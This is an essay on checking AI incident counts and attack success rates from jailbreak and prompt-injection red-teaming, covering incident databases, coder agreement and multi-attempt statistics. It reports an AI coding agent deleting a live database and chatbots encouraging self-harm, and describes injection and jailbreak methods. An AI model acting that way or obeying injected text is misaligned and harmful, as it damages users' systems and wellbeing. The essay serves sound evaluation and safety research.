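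Stanford HAI documents this chart better than the one based on AIID. It links to the OECD search behind the monthly figures. The search covers incidents, but not hazards, from 2 February 2020 to 2 February 2026. Anyone can run it again, but it draws on the live monitor, so it may no longer return 435 for January.

### What the two databases disclose

The table applies AAPOR's disclosure items for content analysis to the AIID guide and to the OECD's description of its current method.

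| Item | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the content | Partly met: every incident lists its reports, but there is no fixed set of outlets | Partly met: names Event Registry but not the individual outlets |
| Unit of analysis | Met: the incident, with rules for its boundaries | Met: the news event, after grouping |
| Dates | Met: a ranked list of dates to use | Partly met: explains the four-day window but not which date decides the month |
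| Inclusion rule | Met: five questions, with examples of cases that fail | Partly met: gives definitions and the order of steps but not the instructions to the models |
| Coders and their agreement | Not met: no number of editors and no measure of agreement | Not met: no comparison with human judgement |
| Use of AI | Partly met: editors must check AI-assisted work against the source, but entries need not mention it | Met: names the model used at each step |

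The OECD's description of its method may also be out of date. The monitor shows a short AI-generated explanation of why it labels an entry an incident or a hazard, so a reader can check individual cases. But some explanations mention categories, such as "complementary information" and "beneficial use", that are missing from the OECD's published method.

The most serious gap in both columns is the lack of any figure for agreement between coders, because so many cases are borderline. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that measured agreement on a related task. Two experts independently read reports from AIID, and the team compared eight language models with them. MIT states that its classification tool agrees with the experts' consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. But the study concerns how to label incidents already in the database,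 and an annual total depends on which cases are included.

AIID could measure how much its totals depend on the choice of editor by having two editors separately decide which of the same 100 submissions to admit. If one admitted 40 and the other 46, readers would know that the choice of editor alone can change a total by around 15%.

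## Checking shares and trends drawn from incident records

A recount can confirm that a database held 362 incidents for 2025 without settling whether AI became more dangerous that year. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count mixes three things: how widely people use AI systems, how often a use causes harm, and how readily people observe and report the harm. As a formula:

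recorded incidents = uses × harm per use × share of harms recorded

Stanford HAI's incident total for 2025 was 1.55 times its total for 2024. Use may have doubled while harm per use fell by 22% and reporting stayed the same, or the share of harms recorded may have risen by 55% while use and harm per use stayed the same. A reader needs separate records of use and reporting to choose between these explanations.

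### How an event reaches a database

Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that a harmful event has to pass before it appears in a public database:

1. Detection: the harm happens and someone is able to notice it.
2. Attribution: someone recognises that an AI system was responsible.
3. Recording: someone makes a record of the harm, and the record survives.
4. Disclosure: the record reaches a person who reports it.
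5. Capture: the database picks up the report.
6. Scope: the event fits the database's definition of an incident.

Losses multiply across the six stages between an event and its entry in the database. If 80% of events passed each stage, about 26% would reach the database, and if half passed each stage, fewer than 2% would. A change at a single stage can also look like a change in the amount of harm. If the share of events passing one stage rises from 40% to 60%, the annual total of recorded incidents grows by half with no additional harm.

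Some kinds of harm get into incident databases much more easily than others. A shocking answer from an American chatbot goes viral, and a dozen outlets cover it. A credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country may do more damage, but no single applicant can afford to pursue it and no journalist writes about it. The share of database entries that involve chatbots therefore depends partly on what makes the news in English.

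Capture is the easiest stage to examine, because AIID publishes the names of its submitters. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) counts the submitters of the 657 incidents in the database on 5 May 2024. Seven names accounted for more than 70% of the incidents, although one was "Anonymous", which may cover many people. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) reports that the top submitters are current or former editors of the database. With so few people submitting most of the incidents, the number recorded could drop just because one of them stopped submitting.

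### A share that an outsider can recompute

An AI agent is a system that acts through tools, for example by running commands or sending emails. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) catalogue failures and security weaknesses in such systems and document in unusual detail how they built the catalogue. They searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press, and found 602 candidates. To find duplicates, they looked for candidates with similar titles or a shared identifier, source or quotation. One curator reviewed every proposed match and merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records.

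Each record in Kumar and colleagues' dataset links to its source and includes a word-for-word quotation that supports it and a permanent identifier. The data files show which record each candidate ended up in and log every merge decision. Kumar and colleagues set aside another 52 leads because they could not retrieve a supporting source. They froze the dataset on 5 September 2026 and number later updates separately, so an outsider can recompute their figures from the same records.

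The abstract reports realized harm in 24% of cases, or 81 of 336. Those 336 cases exclude 151 of the 487 records because they cover only generative AI systems that took the harmful or unsafe action themselves. "Realized" means that a real party suffered a real consequence. The count therefore includes a Replit coding agent that reportedly deleted a live database. It excludes a case in which researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, because nobody documented a harmed customer.

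Whether a record involves realized harm depends heavily on how the event became public. These are the counts for the full catalogue:

| How the event became public | Records | With realized harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure of a weakness | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Real harm occurred in 89% of the attacks and safety failures but in only 2% of the disclosures and demonstrations. The overall share, 38% for the full catalogue, therefore depends mostly on the proportion of each kind of record. If attacks and safety failures made up 60% of the records instead of 41%, the share would be 54%, even if agents behaved as before. For this reason, Kumar and colleagues warn against reading their yearly figures as a trend in risk.

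The mix of records also explains why realized harm in the 336 cases rises from 8% for assistants to 54% for fully autonomous agents. Attacks and safety failures make up almost the same percentages of the records, at 7 of 83 for assistants (8%) and 33 of 59 for fully autonomous agents (56%). The appendix prints these counts, so a reader can find the explanation without the data files.

The Wilson interval around 24% runs from 20% to 29%, but it assumes the records are independent. Many come from the same website, and one researcher's interests can shape dozens of them. Kumar and colleagues therefore grouped the records by the website of their first source. They resampled whole groups with replacement 10,000 times and recalculated the share each time. This widened the interval to between 15% and 38%.

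They also recalculated the share without the largest sources. The largest, a security research site called embracethered.com, contributed 75 records, none of them a case of realized harm. Without it, the share is 31% (81 of 261). Without the ten largest hosts, it is 40% (67 of 166), which is outside both intervals. The gap between 24% and 40% shows how much the result depends on a few publishers, though the 40% is no more correct than the 24%, since removing sources also changes the mix of records.

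Kumar and colleagues decline to report a statistic for agreement between coders. One curator assigned or settled the original labels, and a second person checked all 487 records with those labels in view. A reviewer who sees an existing label may accept it in a borderline case where they would have chosen differently on their own, so agreement between these two people would look better than agreement between independent coders. Kumar and colleagues also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which gives outsiders another reason to want independent labels.

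They do test the effect of one doubtful label, whether the agent itself acted. Of all 380 records with that label, generative or not, 33% involve realized harm. Relabelling the contested records to make that share as low or as high as possible gives a range of 27% to 42%.

### Estimating harm and exposure separately

Mengesha and colleagues try to derive risk from counts by estimating harm and exposure (the opportunities for harm to occur) separately. They start by writing the question in a format called SORT, for subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe: "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" In their main example, they consider conversations in which US users seek support from chatbots over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and ask in how many of these per calendar year the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them.

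For a minimum estimate of harm, a script had a language model read the AIID entries. The model decided whether each entry matched the question and estimated how many harmful events it described. It found 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The assessed harm was 2 events in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. The same search therefore supports very different trends:

| What the reader counts | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
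|---|---|---|---|
| Individual cases | 2 | 6 | 3 times |
| Matching entries | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Assessed harm, low estimate | 2 | 10,014 | about 5,000 times |
| Assessed harm, high estimate | 2 | 110,025 | about 55,000 times |

Two entries cause the jump. One draws on a statement by OpenAI about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other on an assessment of chatbot personas on several platforms that seemed designed to promote suicide and other harms. Neither entry describes a single event. The OpenAI statement is also about people at risk rather than bad answers from a chatbot, so its numbers belong under exposure.

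To discover this, a reader needs the list of matching entries as well as the yearly totals, with the range the model assigned to each entry and its stated reason, which the script requires for every entry. A careful user would also have reached no verdict on the trend, because the script's rules call for none when either year has fewer than three full matches, and 2024 had two. A similar search of the OECD monitor found 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After removing duplicates and general stories, Mengesha and colleagues were left with one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025.

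Because the databases capture so few of these conversations, the team built its main estimate from other sources, in three steps:

1. They estimated the number of people in the US who use a chatbot in a given week, which rose from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
2. They took 0.15% of that number for each week, because OpenAI had reported that this share of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. This gives an exposure of about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
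3. They multiplied by the share of undesired responses, which they derived from OpenAI's published results: 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gives about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

Harm grew by a factor of 1.7 and exposure by a factor of 3, so harm per conversation fell to 0.56 of its earlier level. (The paper prints the calculation as "3/1.7 = 0.55", with the fraction inverted.) Mengesha and colleagues use the label "mitigating" when exposure grows but harm per exposure falls. Their other labels are "escalating" when both grow, "concentrating" when exposure shrinks but harm per exposure grows, "receding" when both shrink, and "unclassifiable". After allowing for uncertainty, they give "mitigating" a weight of 59%, "unclassifiable" 32% and "escalating" 10%.

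The result depends on less evidence than the number of sources suggests. The harm estimate is the exposure estimate multiplied by a failure rate, so an error in the 0.15% cancels out when one is divided by the other. That leaves the failure rate, which is essentially based on OpenAI's report that its own models improved, extended to every other company's chatbots. OpenAI's percentages also come from "challenging" conversations, which may have a higher failure rate than ordinary ones. To check the trend, an outsider would need OpenAI's test conversations and its grades for the answers.

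Crashes of self-driving cars are easier to check because US operators have to report them to a federal regulator, which recorded 537 in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the cars drove 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so the rate fell from 9.4 to about 5.5 crashes per million miles while the count nearly doubled. The 2025 mileage is the weakest figure because it depends on the average of two estimates, 49% and 68%, of the market share of Waymo, the largest operator. Using either estimate alone gives a 2025 rate of about 4.4 or 7.5, both below the 2024 rate.

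### Who assigned the categories

Many published shares concern a category, such as the percentage of incidents that involve physical harm, and the first thing to check is how many entries anyone has labelled for it. AIID hosts a harm taxonomy from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. According to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024), the CSET taxonomy covered 214 of more than 750 incidents, and a second taxonomy, of technical failures, covered 188. Suppose 64 of the 214 labelled entries, or 30%, involve a certain harm. If the other 536 of 750 incidents are unlabelled, the share among all 750 could be anything from 9% to 80%. The 30% is a fair estimate for the whole database only if the labelled entries resemble the rest.

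The next check is whether different people would assign the same labels. Paeth and colleagues found that better definitions and examples reduced the variation between CSET's annotators without eliminating it. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two coders each mark 10% of incidents as severe, they would agree on 82% of them by chance alone. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.44. Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction and also works with more than two coders.

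*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most recent measurement of coder agreement on incident data, from a study of 1,331 incidents involving children. Two team members labelled the incidents independently, and the team measured agreement on a random 150 before the coders settled their differences. Alpha was 0.73 for the type of harm and 0.67 for the type of failure behind it. Kappa was 0.58 for a flag marking cases in which the coders had to assume the worst plausible outcome. By convention, an alpha above 0.80 supports firm conclusions and one between 0.67 and 0.80 only tentative ones, so Jiao and colleagues treat their findings about failures as provisional. Even high agreement would not rule out double counting, because the OECD monitor, which supplied 1,143 of the records, can split one event into several entries.

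Agreement between coders has to be measured before they discuss their disagreements, because the discussion leaves them with identical labels. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, had two coders label 499 incidents and reach consensus on every disagreement. The team released the coded dataset, but anyone who wants to measure agreement needs each coder's labels from before the discussion. Shares of "harm" also depend on the coding rules. When it was unclear whether harm had occurred, Li's team imagined the worst case, so they counted an incident in which a chatbot persuaded someone to have their dog put down as serious harm, on the assumption that the decision was wrong. The Agent Incident Registry would not count harm that nobody had documented, so shares of harm from the two datasets are not comparable.

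A perfect score can also come from too small a sample. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports a kappa of 1.00 between its author and one outside engineer, based on 20 incidents. Agreement on all 20 is compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to 14%, which would put kappa near 0.82. The author discloses that the engineer also wrote a work the paper cites.

Language models now do much of this labelling, and some common checks on them are weak. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) used a model to classify each AIID incident three times and kept the categories that appeared at least twice. This removes random variation, but a model that misapplies a definition will repeat the mistake every time. Comparing the model's labels with human ones is more informative. For *What Comes After Harm?* (2025), three people labelled 200 incidents from AIAAIC, another public repository of AI incidents and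 controversies. They agreed on 93% of the labels for companies' reparative actions, and GPT-4 Turbo matched the human labels 87% of the time. For the people involved, the figures were 90% and 79%. The model then labelled the rest of the 1,060 incidents.

An average can hide categories in which most labels are wrong. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, used three language models to sort 6,639 incidents into categories of security risk. They checked labels by hand and found that precision, the share of labels that are correct, ranged from 13% to 93% across categories. They then corrected their totals for wrong labels and missed cases, using 1,200 incidents that a human reviewer had judged. But they checked precision directly only on security advisories, not on the 342 news-based incidents from AIAAIC. For those,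 the correction starts from an assumption that allows any precision from 0 to 100%.

The self-harm study's validation also had a gap, because Mengesha and colleagues report no agreement figure for the number of harmful events per entry, the field that produced the jump to 10,014. They did compare their model with human raters on whether an entry matched the question. On chatbots, the model's average kappa with the humans was 0.81, against 0.68 among the humans, though they stress that there were too few raters for a proper test.

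### When a biased record can still show a trend

A trend can be right even if every total behind it is far too low. Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more trustworthy than absolute numbers because stable biases cancel out when an analyst compares two periods with the same method. For example, if a database captures 5% of harms in both years and its total doubles, harm has doubled too. Epidemiologists have long used incomplete case reports in a similar way.

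The argument is sound, but it requires evidence that the bias is stable. AIID's bias probably isn't stable, since its editors have changed where they search and the guide they follow. NASA has run a voluntary system for reporting aviation safety problems for decades and, as Kumar and colleagues note, states that these reports cannot establish a total frequency or a stable trend.

One useful record would be a dated log of every submission, including rejected ones, with the submitter, the outlet, the language and whether the submitter came across the story or searched for it. A reader could then recount both years using only the submitters and outlets active in both. If the 55% increase shrank to 10% in that fixed group, most of it would have come from wider collection. New submitters and outlets could not explain the increase if it stayed near 55%. The log would not show changes that happen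 before submission, such as journalists becoming more interested in AI.

To detect those, a reader needs an independent list of events that doesn't rely on the news. The federal crash reports could serve as one. Suppose AIID contained 27 of the 537 crashes from 2024 and 51 of the 1,021 from 2025. It would have captured 5% in both years, and its trend for crashes would be reliable despite the missing 95%. If it contained 27 and 102, the capture rate would have doubled, and the database would show crashes nearly quadrupling when they had not quite doubled. The reader would have to repeat the test for each kind of harm, because a stable capture rate for car crashes is little evidence of a stable rate for deepfake scams, which reach the database through different people.

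## Working out what an attack success rate counts

People who compile incident databases have to wait until harm happens and somebody reports it. Red-teamers carry out the attacks themselves, so they know about every failure as well as every success. But they also choose which goals to pursue, how many attempts to make and what to count as a success, and the attack success rate (ASR) depends on all three.

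### Goals and attempts

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an ASR as an estimate of a probability, much as a poll estimates the opinion of a whole population. Four things define that probability:

- a distribution of goals, D, from which the testers draw each goal P, such as getting help with a phishing website
- the system under test, L, with fixed settings, which produces the response L(P)
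- a success criterion, s, which equals 1 if the system should not have given that response and 0 otherwise
- an aggregation rule, which turns the results of several attempts at a goal into a single result

If the testers try each goal once, the estimand is the one-shot probability:

α₁ = Pr[s(L(P)) = 1]

If they try each goal K times and one success is enough, the estimand is

α_K = Pr[s = 1 for at least one of K responses to P]

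A real test uses a finite list of goals in place of D and a judge with its own error rate in place of s.

Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the name "attack success rate" is misleading, because the figure is usually the share of goals achieved, not the share of attacks that work. Some testers do divide by attempts, and the two rates can differ widely. Suppose a tester achieves one goal on the first attempt, then fails 99 times at a second. The success rate is 50% per goal and 1% per attempt.

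Anthropic's browser test calculates a success rate per attempt by dividing successes by the attacks each model encountered. Anthropic reports 8.0% for Opus 4.5 without extra safeguards and 1.4% with its improved ones, with roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts behind each bar in the chart. The attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment. If the 1.4% comes from 3,200 attempts in 32 environments, about 45 attempts succeeded. Those successes could all have been in one environment or spread across all 32, so the attacker got through in anywhere from 3% to 100% of environments. A company that wants to know whether a persistent attacker will eventually succeed needs the percentage of environments breached, which it can't calculate from the rate per attempt.

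The label "Top-1", common in research on jailbreaks (attacks that get a model to answer requests it should refuse), also leaves the aggregation rule unclear. Suppose one attack template works only on goals 1 to 4 out of 10, and another only on goals 5 to 7. Junjie Chu and colleagues, who compared 17 jailbreak methods in 2024, count a goal as achieved if any template works on it, which gives 70%. The GPTFuzzer paper uses the same label for the success rate of the best single template, which gives 40%. Even that 40% may overstate how well the template works on new goals if the testers chose it for its results on these ten.

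### One try against 392

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that one attempt fails is 1 − p, and the chance that all K fail is (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 0.01, this gives 10% for 10 attempts, 63% for 100 and 98% for 392.

The number of attempts each method got decided one published comparison of jailbreaks. In 2023 Yangsibo Huang and colleagues tested their own method, Generation Exploitation, against an older one, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, on Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat model. They reported attack success rates of 0.89 and 0.31 and concluded that their method was more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues used the description of the set-up to work out what each figure counts. For every goal, Huang's team collected 392 responses with their own method, had a scoring model pick the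 most promising one and sent that to the judge. With the older method they collected only one response. So 0.89 roughly estimates how often at least one of 392 responses succeeds, while 0.31 estimates how often a single response does.

Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to ranking two medical treatments by two-year survival for one and three-year survival for the other. The newer attack method may still be better, but these two figures are not evidence that it is. The older method generated 500 candidate attacks for each goal before producing its final one. A fairer test would have counted the older method as successful on a goal if any of 392 of those candidates had worked.

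The team also ran two experiments to measure how much the extra tries affected the success rate. In the first, they collected 49 responses to each of Huang's 100 goals under each of the model's settings. On the 13B chat model, the one-shot success rate stayed near 20% under almost all settings, but the share of goals with at least one success in 49 tries rose steeply as the settings made the responses more random.

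A one-shot average can hide this difference because it does not show how successes are spread across goals. If 20% of goals always succeed and the rest never do, the rate is 20% for both one try and 49 tries. If every goal succeeds 20% of the time, the one-shot rate is also 20%, but the rate for 49 tries is almost 100%. In the experiment, more randomness made many goals less likely to succeed on a given try, but it also gave a small chance to others that had practically none, and 49 tries are often enough for a small chance to produce a success.

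The second experiment concerned the 17 methods that Chu's team had compared. Each method had about 50 tries per goal, but the baseline, the plain question with no jailbreak, had only one. Chouldechova and colleagues gave the baseline 50 tries too, and its success rate on Llama 2 7B Chat reached 0.83. The best of the 17 methods had scored 0.88, give or take 0.04, on that model, and most of the others were below 0.6. The two teams used different judges, so the gap between 0.83 and 0.88 means little. But a method that scores below 0.6 with 50 tries seems to do worse than repeating the plain question. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports a new method's success over many tries first show that it beats plain repetition.

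### The Claude Opus 4.5 figures

Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, transcribes a chart from Anthropic's launch announcement that compares Opus 4.5 with four other models on Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark. The fourth column below shows the rate the formula predicts for ten independent attempts if every goal has the same p.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts, measured | 10 attempts, predicted | 100 attempts, measured |
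|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% | 74% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% | 74% | 87.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.3% | 51.1% | 58% | 85.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3% | 41.9% | 53% | 72.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 38% | 63.0% |

The formula predicts an attack success rate of more than 99% for every model over a hundred attempts, so all five resisted attacks much better than their one-attempt rates would imply.

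One explanation is that the goals are not equally hard. If attacks never work on 37% of the goals and work 7.5% of the time on the rest, the formula gives 4.7% for one attempt, 34.1% for ten and 63.0% for a hundred, very close to the measured rates for Opus 4.5. Another explanation is that the attempts are not independent. If many of the attacks are similar, a model that resists one will probably resist the others, so a hundred attempts are less effective than a hundred different attacks would be. Under this explanation, ten attempts against Opus 4.5 were equivalent to about 8.5 independent ones, and a hundred to about 21.

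The explanations lead to different forecasts. If the model is immune on 37% of the goals, an attacker with a thousand attempts still succeeds on at most 63%. If the attacks were just too similar, an attacker with fresh ideas would succeed on more. The three percentages fit both explanations, so a reader needs the result of every attempt, sorted by goal and attack, to choose between them. Even then, a goal that no attempt achieved in 100 tries could have a true success rate of up to about 3% per attempt, by the rule of three.

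The number of attempts allowed also affects comparisons between models. Gemini 3 Pro's attack success rate is 2.7 times that of Opus 4.5 at one attempt, 1.8 times at ten and 1.5 times at a hundred. GPT-5.1's rate is slightly higher than Gemini 3 Pro's at one attempt but lower at ten.

Gray Swan collected the attacks behind these rates from thousands of expert red-teamers and kept a subset that had worked on several models, so the rates don't measure how often an ordinary attack succeeds. Willison reads the chart as showing that single attempts at prompt injection (hiding instructions in material that a model processes) still work one time in 20. That holds for this set, but a random attack from the web might work much less often, and one written specifically for Opus 4.5 might work more often.

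The gap between predicted and measured rates is smaller on the benchmark that Anthropic used for Claude Opus 5, where attacks succeed less often. Schneier on Security quotes success rates for Claude Opus 4.8 of 0.5% at one attempt and 5.5% within 15 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the rate within 15 would be 7.2%.

### How few goals a rate can rest on

Anthropic doesn't report the number of goals in its tests with Shade, Gray Swan's adaptive attack tool, but a reader can estimate it with the whole-number arithmetic that the GRIM test uses. In the coding tests, the four rates at 200 attempts are 10.0%, 17.5%, 70.0% and 87.5%. The smallest number of goals that allows all four is 40, with counts of 4, 7, 28 and 35. In the computer-use tests, the rates at 200 attempts are 0%, 14.3%, 28.6%, 85.7% and 92.9%, and the smallest number that fits is 14. A multiple such as 28 would also fit,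 but with hundreds of goals it would be very unlikely for every rate to be a multiple of one-fourteenth.

The one-attempt rates in the same table must have a different denominator. Opus 4.5 in its standard mode has a rate of 0.71%, which is impossible with fewer than 140 cases. If Shade made 200 attempts at each of 14 goals, 0.71% would be 20 successes in 2,800 attempts, and the 28.6% at 200 attempts would mean that all 20 successes came from four goals. The left-hand column would then be a rate per attempt and the right-hand column a rate per goal. Anthropic does not state this, so a reader would have to ask.

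With 14 goals, a large change in the percentage can reflect a change of only one or two goals. Extra safeguards halved the 200-attempt rate for Opus 4.5 in standard mode from 28.6% to 14.3%, or from four goals to two. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking, the safeguards cut the one-attempt rate from 14.2% to 9.1% but appeared to raise the 200-attempt rate from 85.7% to 92.9%, a difference of one goal. Opus 4.5 with extended thinking had no successful attacks, and Anthropic describes the benchmark as fully saturated. However, no successes on 14 goals is compatible with a true rate of up to 19% on similar goals. VentureBeat's comparison table reproduces the 0% but omits the 28.6% rate in standard mode.

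The next model also seems to have been tested on a small number of goals. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface with extended thinking, succeeded 17.8% of the time at one attempt. At 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them, which match 11 and 8 goals out of 14. If all the goals were equally difficult, 200 attempts with an average success rate of 17.8% would almost certainly achieve every one. The three goals that were never achieved without safeguards must therefore have been much harder than the rest, or else Shade kept repeating approaches that did not work on them.

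### Calculating the rate from attempt records

A reader with the records can calculate the ASR for any budget up to the number of attempts made. Suppose the testers recorded n attempts at a goal, of which c succeeded. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k of those attempts, where C(n, k) is the number of combinations, and C(n − c, k) of them contain no success. The estimated chance of at least one success in k tries is

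1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

If fewer than k attempts failed, every set of k attempts includes a success, so the estimate is 1. The ASR is the average of these estimates over all goals. Researchers who test code-writing models call the same formula pass@k.

This invented example has four goals with 100 attempts each:

| Goal | Attempts (n) | Successes (c) | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
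| A | 100 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 100 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| C | 100 | 4 | 4% | 35% | 100% |
| D | 100 | 16 | 16% | 84% | 100% |
| Average | | | 5% | 30% | 50% |

Someone who had only the 5% and assumed equal goals would have predicted 40% for ten tries and over 99% for a hundred.

To fill in such a table, a reader needs one row for each attempt, with the goal, the attack, the attempt's place in the sequence, the model's response and the judge's verdict. Crashed attempts need a row too, since leaving them out changes n. The place in the sequence matters because the formula treats attempts as interchangeable, which suits repeated sampling of the same prompt but not an adaptive attacker like Shade, whose 150th attempt builds on what it learned from the first 149. For adaptive attacks, the right calculation is the number of goals on which the attacker had succeeded by attempt k, divided by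 the total number of goals.

The formula also fails if the attacker stops at the first success. Then c is always 1 for a goal the attacker achieves, and a lucky early success makes the estimated rate too high. If the true p is 5% and the attacker keeps trying until an attack works, the average of c/n over many goals is about 16%. The reader can avoid this mistake if the log records the stopping rule.

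Few researchers publish enough detail for an outside reader to work out what an attack success rate (ASR) counts. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed jailbreak studies and found that definitions of ASR are often ambiguous and that the released code often omits the calculation. They ran their own experiments because the logged data from earlier studies was not detailed enough to reanalyse.

### Whether the goals are harmful

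An attack success rate can be calculated correctly from questions that aren't harmful. Chu's team wrote 160 questions for their comparison, ten for each of 16 categories that AI companies prohibit. Without any jailbreak, one-shot success rates ranged from 31% for Llama 2 7B Chat to 52% for Vicuna 7B, and were between 80% and 94% in some categories. Chouldechova and colleagues read the questions and found that many are harmless, which is a simpler explanation for these rates than very unsafe models. One question in the adult content category, for example, asks for tips on using adult dating apps.

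They examined the political category most closely, and compared its ten prompts with the version of OpenAI's usage policy that was probably in force during the study. The policy prohibited political campaigning and lobbying, including campaign materials aimed at particular demographic groups. Answering one prompt would clearly violate the policy, answering seven would be borderline, and answering the other two would clearly not violate it. Most of the prompts begin with "Can you", so a model could reasonably treat them as questions about its abilities. One prompt asks for campaign materials for different demographic groups but never mentions politics, and Meta's Llama 3 treated it as a question about marketing. Llama 3 refused to answer the one prompt that clearly called for a violation, which asked how to target undecided voters with AI-generated messages.

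Chu and colleagues reported an ASR above 0.80 for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and presented it as a failure of OpenAI's explicit ban. Even if all seven borderline prompts count as breaches, only 8 of the 10 prompts break the rules, so a rate above 0.80 must include answers to prompts that Chouldechova and colleagues consider harmless. A model could score 90% while refusing the only request that clearly broke the rules.

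The classification is open to dispute. The policy also prohibited "facilitating" these activities, and a strict reader might count general advice on running a campaign as facilitating them. But anyone can repeat the classification, because the prompts are public and Chouldechova and colleagues give a reason for each verdict. To do so, a reader needs the full list of prompts and a dated copy of the policy, which OpenAI has since changed several times.

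Valid prompts are not enough to compare categories. If a model's ASR is 60% for adult content and 20% for hate speech, its defences against hate speech may be stronger, or the testers may have written harder prompts for it. Chouldechova and colleagues know of no established way to match difficulty across categories. They accept such a comparison if the prompts in each category are a fair sample of what users actually ask, rather than prompts researchers made up, because the rates then describe how often the model misbehaves in practice.

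### Questions for a system card

In the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 its most robust model to date on an external benchmark called Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI). The table uses this claim as an example, listing what a reader should ask about any attack success rate and how much of each answer is in the card's summary and introduction.

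| Question | Answer in the summary and introduction |
|---|---|
| What is a goal, and how many were there? | No description or number |
| Is the rate per goal or per attempt? | No rate |
| How many attempts did the attacker get, and could it adapt? | No budget |
| Who chose the goals and attacks? | An outside party, without a name |
| Which model did the testers attack, and with which safeguards? | Mythos 5.1, in its final version unless a section states otherwise |
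| What is the comparison? | Anthropic's earlier models |

A reader can look for the missing answers in the card's section on external red-teaming, which begins on page 82, and compare them with the earlier figures. Opus 5 had a rate of 0.2% at one attempt and 2.0% within 15, so if the benchmark and budgets are unchanged, Mythos 5.1 should be below at least one of those. The number of goals also matters. With 1,000 independent goals, a measured 2.0% has a Wilson interval from 1.3% to 3.1%, so an improvement of a few tenths of a percentage point could easily be chance.

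A reader also needs to check which safeguards the tested model had. Anthropic says in one place that Mythos 5.1 has "more permissive safeguards" and in another that it has none. Most customers use Fable 5.1, which has the same weights but additional safeguards, so the rate for Mythos 5.1 may not apply to them. Anthropic generally takes figures for other developers' models from those developers or from public leaderboards, and runs only some of the tests itself. Before comparing such a figure with Anthropic's own, a reader has to ask the same questions about the other developer's test.

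## Checking who or what judged an attack successful

An attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that a judge, human or automated, marked as successful. The judge can mistake a failed attack for a success or miss a real one, so an outside reader has to find out how the judge reached its verdicts and compare some of them with the model's responses.

### Five kinds of judge

The simplest judge is a program that searches each response for phrases typical of refusals, such as "I cannot", and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. Anyone with the list of phrases and the responses can repeat the scoring exactly, but the method is crude. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tests a list of 37 phrases that includes "never" and "is not", so a convincing phishing email containing "is not" would count as a refusal.

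A trained classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples to separate successful attacks from failed ones. The HarmBench classifier, a common choice, labels an attack successful if the response is an instance of the behaviour the attacker requested. A checker can rerun this classifier because its developers released it, but also needs to know the settings used. Wan and colleagues, for example, gave it only the first 1,500 characters of each response. OpenAI's moderation service is harder to rerun because the company hosts it and can change the underlying model.

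The third kind of judge is a general-purpose language model with written instructions. The instructions range from one line asking for a harm score between 1 and 5 to a detailed rubric. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) describes two structured versions. StrongREJECT first checks for a refusal, then rates how specific and convincing the answer is. JADES splits the harmful question into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each. The records for these judges are the prompt, a score for every response and the cutoff that turns scores into verdicts.

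When people judge the attacks, the records are their written guideline and, if the testers kept them, each person's separate labels. The last kind of judge is a script that checks the state of the system after an attack on an AI agent, for example whether a file is gone or a planted password reached the attacker's server. To check the verdict, a reader needs only the script and a record of the system before and after the attack. The script won't count a response as a success merely because it sounds harmful, but it detects only the outcomes its author thought of.

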